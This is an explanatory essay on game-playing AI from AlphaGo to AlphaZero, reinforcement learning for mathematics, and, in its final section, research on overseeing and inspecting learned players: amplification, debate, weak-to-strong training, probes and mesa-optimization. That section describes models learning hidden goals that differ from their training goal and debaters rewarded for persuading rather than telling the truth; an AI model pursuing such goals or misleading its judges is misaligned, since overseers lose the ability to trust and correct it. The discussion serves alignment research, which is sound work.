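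DeepMind trained the network that suggested moves on about 30 million positions from strong players' games on an online server, until it could predict the human player's move 57 per cent of the time. A copy then improved by self-play and beat the original in 80 per cent of their games. DeepMind used the copy to generate 30 million new games and trained the network that predicted winners on one position from each. Successive positions are nearly identical, and when DeepMind had trained the network on whole games, it memorized their results. The search worked better with suggestions from the weaker, human-trained network, presumably because people consider a wider variety of moves.

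The resulting program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play in such a position. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be a strong move, and many people took it as proof that a machine could be creative. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's network had calculated a probability of about one in 10,000 that a person would play it.

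Those odds show that AlphaGo did more than imitate people, because its search overrode the patterns it had learned from them. Ashby had described this kind of selection by results in 1952. But an unlikely move need not be creative. In the fourth game, Lee found a winning move that the network had given an equally low probability, and AlphaGo replied with several surprising but bad moves.

After the second game, Yudkowsky observed in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that the games had looked even to human experts before AlphaGo won them. One reason is that AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of winning by half a point over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty. He later added a note that AlphaGo's loss in game four had invalidated part of his argument, since a position that looked even to experts might really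 be even.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo had started by learning from human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems, and announced a version that used none. It received the rules of Go and learned everything else from self-play. For any position, a single network now produced both a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win.

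The training loop in Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* works like this:

1. The program starts from the current position and runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play to a new position and scores it with the network.
2. It counts how many simulations went through each possible move. The shares of these visits form a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it draws on looking ahead.
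3. It chooses a move according to π and repeats the process until the game ends. The result, z, is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The search would waste most of its simulations if it spread them evenly, and it would miss good moves if it trusted the network completely. At each position, it therefore follows the move with the highest value of

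Q + C × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, or 0 if none have. P is the network's probability for the move, also called its prior. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and "total visits" is the number of tries for all moves in that position. The constant C sets how much the program explores.

Suppose C is 1 and the search has visited a position ten times, always trying the same move. That move has a prior of 0.6 and an average value of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 + 0.6 × √10 / 11, or about 0.67. A move with a prior of 0.3 that the search has never tried scores 0 + 0.3 × √10 / 1, or about 0.95. The search tries the new move next, although it has no evidence yet that the move is good.

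Now, after 11 visits, the old move scores about 0.68 and the new one scores its value plus 0.50. The search tries the new move again if the network rates the resulting position at 0.3, but returns to the old move if the rating is only 0.1. The program can therefore drop a bad suggestion after one visit and still come back to it later. The short lists that Bernstein and Kotok used risked ruling out a move permanently.

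For training, DeepMind combined the network's errors into one number, called the loss, and adjusted the weights to reduce it:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. If the network rated a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. If the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search divided its visits 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the term is about 1.04. It would fall to 0.94 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term is the sum of the squares of the network's weights, θ, multiplied by a small constant, and it discourages extreme weights.

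The network therefore keeps learning to reach, without searching, conclusions that previously took it 1,600 simulations. Once it has learned them, the same number of simulations takes the search further. The loop resembles a method that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already proposed for training systems that people could supervise. Search was still important after training. The network alone was rated about 3,050, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, but with search it was rated about 5,190.

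DeepMind also had to avoid promoting a network that had won by luck, so a new network replaced the current one in self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it. An equally strong network would pass this test only about 2 per cent of the time.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had beaten top professionals online.

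### AlphaZero and the return of selective search

In December 2017 DeepMind applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the new program, AlphaZero, did not take advantage of the symmetry of the Go board. Its designers gave it no chess knowledge beyond the rules.

| Program | Learned from | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | self-play, with some hand-made features | 1.5 million games | lost to Robertie by 1 point in 40 games |
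| AlphaGo | 30 million positions from human games, then self-play | several months | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | self-play | 3 days, 4.9 million games | beat that AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | self-play | 9 hours, 44 million games | beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws |

Stockfish was one of the strongest conventional chess programs, but critics objected that DeepMind had used an old version, with little memory and a fixed minute for each move. In a fuller test published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest. By Elo's formula, its lead was about 50 rating points, down from about 100 in the earlier test, so the critics had a point, but AlphaZero was still the stronger player.

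AlphaZero won with far less searching than Stockfish. DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Shannon had recommended selective search in 1949, but programmers abandoned it in the 1970s because their rules for choosing moves were unreliable. AlphaZero's network, which had learned from millions of games, chose much better. The smaller search did not really save computing, because scoring one position with a large network takes a great many calculations, and DeepMind used about 5,000 specialized processors to generate the training games. AlphaZero also still examined far more positions than de Groot's chess master, who had looked at 44 in all.

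*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. DeepMind used the same method for each game but trained a separate network each time, so the network that played chess could not play Go.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about whether one AI system might improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an outcome they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought this likely. Hanson expected progress to come from many companies, each contributing specialized parts and knowledge. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the new program was evidence for his view.

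He wrote that people had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and that AlphaGo Zero had discarded all of it and become stronger. Such knowledge was supposed to prevent sudden gains. A single laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero, a fairly simple system, without buying components from a wider market. In about two years, computers had gone from hardly challenging professionals to playing far better than any of them, without any program needing to improve its own design.

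Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he thought a machine that could do most human jobs would be complicated too. He accepted that simple tools could be powerful, but doubted that this was the last one needed. He considered progress in AI slow when averaged over all kinds of work.

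The three days of training that impressed Yudkowsky are less striking as a measure of how fast a machine learns. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of about 200 moves each, at about 0.4 seconds a move. That adds up to more than 12 years of machine time, which DeepMind fitted into three days by running many games at once. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero learned in so few days because it practised so much, which was possible because the rules of Go provide a perfect simulation that takes very little computation to run.

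*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) lists the properties that make Go an easy problem for a learning program: nothing is hidden, nothing happens by chance, and games are easy to simulate and score. It argues that the only difficult thing about Go is the number of possible moves. Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection and answered that people had the same advantages and still needed centuries. That is a fair reply about Go, but it does not show that a machine could learn to run a company or treat patients in the same way, since nobody can simulate these easily or score the results exactly.

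In an older objection, a commenter on the forum thread *[Link] AlphaGo* argued that someone could have reached the conclusion Yudkowsky drew from AlphaGo just as easily when programs mastered checkers or chess. At that time, people believed that searching through combinations was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained.

One participant who found Hanson more convincing said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would change their mind. Language models soon began to provide one. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, commented on Yudkowsky's post that much of it applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. Both models combined a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power, and they beat many specialized systems.

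This supports Yudkowsky on how simple a fairly general system can be. The record favours Hanson on human knowledge, because language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had learned from none.

### Rewards for correct answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text that people have written, which makes it good at imitation. Training by reward can then favour whatever works, as self-play did in Go, if a computer can check the results automatically. In mathematics, it can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, and in programming, it can run the code against tests.

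In a common version of the method, the model attempts the same problem several times, writing out its intermediate steps each time. A checker gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training makes the words in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences. Michie had done much the same when he changed his tic-tac-toe program to compare each result with its recent average.

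If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. The problems must therefore be neither too easy nor too hard. Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the program. A designer who trains a language model, however, has to keep finding harder problems with known answers.

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. One of its models, R1-Zero, learned to reason without worked examples from people, and its score on a difficult American high-school competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo's but gave it up, partly because text can continue in vastly more ways than a game of Go.

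When a model is rewarded only for its final answer, it gets the same reward for making two mistakes that cancel out as for reasoning correctly. Writing proofs in Lean, a programming language, avoids this problem because a computer can check every step. In 2024 DeepMind used a version of AlphaZero's method to train a system called AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. Lean's checks don't show whether a problem is worth solving or whether someone has translated it correctly from ordinary mathematics.

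### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarized what followed in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and were struggling with high-school competitions in 2024, but by 2025 they could win a gold medal at the Olympiad. In an interview that the research institute Epoch AI had published by March 2026, the interviewer still asked whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem. People had solved only one of the seven problems, each of which has a $1 million prize.

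In September 2026 OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve another problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The company then released more than 300 results in a single week. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) unreservedly called this an achievement, but pointed out that people had chosen the problems and given the models the history of earlier work on them.

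On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

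Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

### Is mathematics better evidence than chess?

In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who were Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argued that mathematicians could see this speed for themselves without relying on AI companies' claims. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have named solved Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic. Aaronson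 (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, dated the first signs to AlphaGo and criticized people who kept choosing a new test after machines passed the old one.

Shannon had foreseen in 1950 that some people would respond to a skilled chess machine by narrowing their idea of thinking. In the case of chess, they turned out to be right. In 1958 Simon expected a computer to become chess champion and to prove an important new theorem within ten years. He believed that a champion chess machine would show how people think, but people learned very little about that from Deep Blue.

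Mathematics is better evidence for two reasons. The same language model that proves theorems can write programs and explain a contract, whereas Deep Blue could not play checkers. A method that companies first developed on school mathematics and simple coding also helps with many other tasks, unlike most of what went into Deep Blue.

But a computer can check the answer in mathematics, as in chess, and this similarity matters most for training. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls even GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. Its results in mathematics are strong evidence about other tasks with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about the decisions that Simon and Newell called ill-structured, such as how to word a sick-leave policy.

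Patel nevertheless changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that it was most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument avoids the mistake that people made with chess, because it does not assume that a machine that is good at mathematics must be good at everything. It runs roughly as follows:

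1. AI systems have become extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, as mathematics shows.
2. Much of AI research consists of such problems. A researcher can measure, for example, whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text it has not seen.
3. AI systems will therefore soon do this research as well as the best people, and much faster.
4. Improvements in AI methods tend to apply widely. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it proved useful for nearly everything else.
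5. Narrow skill at AI research will therefore lead to machines with general ability.

Patel also had evidence more direct than mathematics. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, mostly because it used AI in its research.

The second step is the most doubtful. A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because a system can score higher on a poor one without becoming more useful. Patel suggested measures that would be harder to exploit, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. These are good tests of general ability, but a test that produces one answer after a long training run guides a researcher much less than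 a Lean checker, which can reject a faulty step at once.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the later steps. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In the same debate, Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Such an explosion would require AI systems to keep finding much better methods with roughly the same computers and data, with each improvement making the next one easier over a very long stretch. Erdil did not think the evidence justified much confidence that this would happen. His median forecast for the full automation of work was 2040.

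He doesn't doubt what AI can already do, and he expected that within a year it would be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The mathematical results can't settle his disagreement with Patel, because they show that machines can solve hard problems people have already defined, but not how much faster AI would improve if the same machines did the research. Lambert (2026) takes a similar position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years, without becoming very different in kind.

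### What a solved problem is worth

On September 11, 2026, a week after news of the Navier–Stokes solution, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Tao (2026) posted on his blog. They accepted that language models could now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using these problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

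A famous problem used to be a good proxy because solving one required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Fields medallist Timothy Gowers gives a small example of what people can gain even from failure. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by writing down the differences between successive cubes: 1, 7, 19, 37. The differences between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the differences between those are all 6. He discovered that fourth powers, fifth powers and so on also end in a constant, which is 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to the power. He learned more from looking for the proof than he would have if a machine had given it to him.

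McCarthy made a similar complaint when he compared computer chess to racing fruit flies. But a chess program that won without teaching anybody how people think had only won a game, while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would settle a question mathematicians want answered and give them a result they could safely build on.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would seem less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argued that mathematicians' idea of understanding had changed before. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and interpreting what a machine produces might likewise take a whole community.

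The Riemann proof, two months later, was a much harder case than any of these. Like Thompson's table of chess endings, it is certainly correct but gives people almost no help in seeing why. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a version that mathematicians could read ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

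## Overseeing, inspecting and attacking learned players, 2017 to 2026

Computers could check every step of the Riemann proof even though people could not read it, but no program can check most of the decisions that people might want to hand over to a machine. A self-taught player evaluates moves with millions of learned weights, so its designers can't look up why it ranks one move above another or where it will go wrong. Since 2017, researchers have used Go and chess programs to study how people could supervise such a system, what they can learn by looking inside it, and how an opponent can exploit its weaknesses.

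### Iterated amplification

In October 2017, just after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Paul Christiano described the program as a proof of concept for training powerful AI systems that still do what people want. His post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, compares AlphaGo Zero's training loop with his own proposal, iterated amplification. The program found good moves by searching, and its network learned to choose those moves without searching. Christiano wanted to do the same with a system that answers questions. It would break a hard question into easier ones, answer those and combine the results. Training would then teach it to answer the hard question in one step.

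*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method for tasks that are too complicated for people to demonstrate or judge, where designers might otherwise settle for an easier proxy objective. Suppose a system can only add two numbers. Three calls to it can add four numbers, with one call for each pair and one for the two subtotals. Training on such examples produces a system that adds four numbers in one step. Five calls to that system add 16 numbers, and after another round of training, 17 calls add 256, without anyone having to know the sum in advance.

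Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and Christiano did not know where to get one that faithfully tracked what people care about. Amplification would instead start with a weak system that already tried to do what people wanted, and make it more capable while preserving that aim. He thought letting the system think for longer might do this. He rejected AlphaGo Zero's tree search for this purpose, because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep the system aligned.

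Christiano got some details of AlphaGo Zero wrong. The reader fig pointed out in *fig's shortform* that Christiano described it as playing games out to the end during its search, which only the earlier AlphaGo did. The earlier program also used tree search only in live play, after its training. AlphaGo Zero made search part of training, and Christiano's comparison depends on that change.

A more serious difference is that AlphaGo Zero keeps checking its predictions against real results, because somebody wins every game of Go, even if both players move at random. A system that answers its own subquestions has no such signal, as a commenter on Christiano's post noted. Suppose the system that adds 16 numbers gets one call in a hundred wrong. All 17 calls are right only about 84 per cent of the time (0.99^17), so about one in six of the next system's training examples contains a mistake. Training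 may average out random mistakes, but it will reproduce those the system makes every time.

AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, objected that a more capable Go program is automatically closer to what its designers want, because they want it to win, whereas an AI adviser could become more capable without becoming more faithful to its user. Yudkowsky's objection, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was broader. He could see no concrete version of the scheme in which all the parts worked at once, and he thought Christiano's answers to some difficulties made others worse.

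### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using competition to help a human supervisor. Two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so they could train by self-play, as AlphaZero did.

A novice can't tell whether AlphaZero has chosen a good move in Go. But if a second copy of AlphaZero replies with its best countermove and the two play to the end, the novice only has to count the score. Fully justifying the move would take the whole game tree, but one game between two strong players is evidence about it. Irving and colleagues hoped that a debate could likewise let a person follow a single line of argument when the full tree of arguments is too large to read.

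One of their examples is a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13):

1. Alice has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. She says that four primes are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second number.
2. Alice divides the three into two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the two.
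3. Alice says that one of them is 8 or 9 and the other is 10 or 11. Bob challenges the first.
4. Alice has to say which number she means, and chooses 9. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses.

The judge only has to add small numbers and test one of them. Each round halves the range, so it would take about 20 rounds to expose a false count of the primes below a million.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can settle only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. If the same judge listens to two perfect debaters, they can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Real debaters are not perfect, so this result shows what debate could do at best.

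Whether debate works in practice depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The claim holds in the example only because Bob knows the right count for every range. If he doesn't have enough computing power to find out, Alice may get away with her answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses this with debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer can expect to do better even with limited computing.

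In the 2018 experiment, the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, and the debaters chose which ones. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, and with four, from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. This was an easy case for honesty, because a debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not lie about its colour. Researchers later tested debate with language models, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the improvement stated in its title.

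The comparison between debate and Go breaks down because a human judge can be wrong, and self-play would then reward whatever persuades the judge. The rules of Go determine the right winner whatever the players do, so self-play can only reward better Go. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also notes that few problems naturally take the form of a game with one winner and one loser.

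Questions about values are harder still. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, the debaters argue over whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. One says the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can check both statements. But if the choice depends on whether warm beaches are worth more than mountains, the debate can't end with a simple check like testing whether 9 is prime.

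### Weak teachers and strong students

People may also have to train machines on tasks that the machines do better than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a small language model in the place of the human teacher. Their experiment had three stages:

1. A small model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
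2. A much larger model trained on those labels.
3. For comparison, another copy of the larger model trained on the correct answers.

They then worked out how much of the gap between teacher and student the faulty labels had closed:

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher solves 40 per cent of the problems, the student solves 50 per cent, and the ceiling is 80 per cent. The student has then recovered a quarter of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

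One task was to find the best first move in chess puzzles from the website Lichess. The students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40 per cent with teachers closer to their own size. For any given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. This trend is discouraging because human teachers would fall further behind as the machines improved.

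When Burns and colleagues inserted two models of intermediate size, each learning from the one before, the largest students did much better at chess. The same method helped only slightly on ordinary language tasks, where a model at the level of GPT-2 could already close about half of the gap to GPT-4. It did not help at all in predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the closest of the three tasks to learning what people value. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap on that task.

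The experiment was also easier than the real problem in some ways. The models had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who were good at these tasks, so the teacher may only have had to bring out knowledge that was already there. A future model might also be much better at imitating its human teachers' mistakes than these students were at imitating a small model's. While developing their methods, the researchers repeatedly checked them against the correct answers, which teachers who don't know those answers can't do. The researchers did set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for a fairer test.

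A follow-up, *Trust Functions* (2026), has the training process learn when to trust the weak teacher. It too includes chess puzzles among its tests. Each puzzle has a listed best move, so a move can be scored as correct if it matches.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

When supervisors can't judge a machine's answers, they may still be able to find out how it reached them. Samuel could print a list of his checkers program's leading features, but AlphaZero's network has no such list. After each of its 20 main layers, the network represents the position as 16,384 numbers, called activations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for familiar chess ideas in these activations.

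The team used probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a concept from the activations of one layer. For example, a probe might use a weighted sum of a few activations to predict whether a player still has both bishops. The team trained the probes on positions from human games and tested them on different positions. They wrote 116 concepts themselves and took others from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8. They also trained probes on the raw board position, to distinguish what the network had computed from what could be predicted directly from the board.

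Many of the probes succeeded, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. By 64,000 of its million training steps, a probe halfway through the network accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Many concepts became much easier to predict around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. Early in training, its evaluations depended mostly on the number of pieces. King safety and piece mobility became important only later.

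The probe made its worst errors in 12 positions, where it rated White's chances far above Stockfish's own score. In every one, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search follows them to the end, as Shannon had advised, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network apparently looked at least one move ahead.

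A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured only correlation. Some concepts, many involving pawns, were hard or impossible to predict. Probing also can't find concepts that people have not already named.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unnamed chess ideas by searching AlphaZero's activations for patterns that accompanied particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained something missing from human games and another program could learn it from examples. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all rated above 2600.

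Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
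| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Four grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, but the numbers are small, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group practised without seeing the lines. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but played a different one.

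In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and his or her score on puzzles of this kind rose from zero out of four to two out of four. The lesson on another concept, putting space and active pieces above winning back a lost pawn, was unsuccessful. A grandmaster found the right move before the lesson and missed a similar one after it.

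Michie had wanted machines to stay within the human window, where people can follow them. This experiment suggests that expert players can widen the window a little by studying the machine, though it relied on four of the best players in the world and a game with centuries of theory behind it.

### Whether a network can learn to search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked whether training could produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process that produced it the base optimizer. A system must do this kind of search to qualify as an optimizer. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it keeps water in a bottle only as people designed it to, without searching for ways to do so.

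A mesa-optimizer's goal could differ from the one its designers used in training, as long as both goals led to the same behaviour there. Hubinger and colleagues called the problem of making the two goals match inner alignment. This problem adds to Wiener's warning, because designers could train a machine on exactly the right purpose and it could still learn to pursue a different one.

In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 recent studies of chess and did not accept good moves alone as evidence of looking ahead, because a player may simply recognize a pattern. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for better evidence inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its tree search and studied the network alone, which rates every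 legal move in a single pass. Even without tree search, the network reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this in several ways on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not:

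- They ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied the activations for one square into the original run. When they did this at the tenth layer for the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example), the damage was typically enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The most important of the unrelated squares would have cut it only to about 37 per cent.
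- They found a connection that often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first one. Setting this one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, was enough in more than a tenth of the puzzles to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 or less.
- A probe could predict the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy. For where that move would land, a probe trained on a network with random weights managed only 15 per cent.

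The first two results are stronger evidence than McGrath's probes, because they show that the network uses the information. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, and they followed only one line of play in each. They did not test whether the network compares different lines, which is what they meant by search.

Cruz (2025) took up that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found traces of moves as far as the seventh ply, though the most distant were faint. In a set of 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other. This is some evidence that the network evaluates more than one possible line.

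But look-ahead does not always determine which move Leela's network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles that the network solved at an earlier layer but got wrong in its final output. Many of the solutions were sacrifices, which the network usually replaced with quiet moves. Its look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the later layers gave increasing weight to cautious play.

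Sandmann and colleagues tested whether caution was the cause by altering the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129 with the best version of the change. They also ran the search that generates Leela's training targets and found that it put 93 per cent of its visits on the correct moves. The training goal would therefore have favoured those moves, and the network had probably carried over a habit that works in ordinary games.

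In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's calculations into parts that people could interpret and found a similar case. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for another capture. They traced the low probability to the network giving too much weight to a pawn's role in defence.

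These studies do not settle whether Leela's network is a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer would have to generate several possibilities, score them against a goal and choose among them by score. Cruz's results are relevant to the first requirement, but none of the experiments isolates a goal inside the network, and Sandmann's results show that the network's choice can contradict its own look-ahead. Leela's training also encouraged look-ahead unusually strongly, because the network learned from the results of a tree search. If the network had anything like a goal, it would concern only the chessboard. Jenner and colleagues made no claim about language models, and suggested Leela as a safe setting for studying learned optimization.

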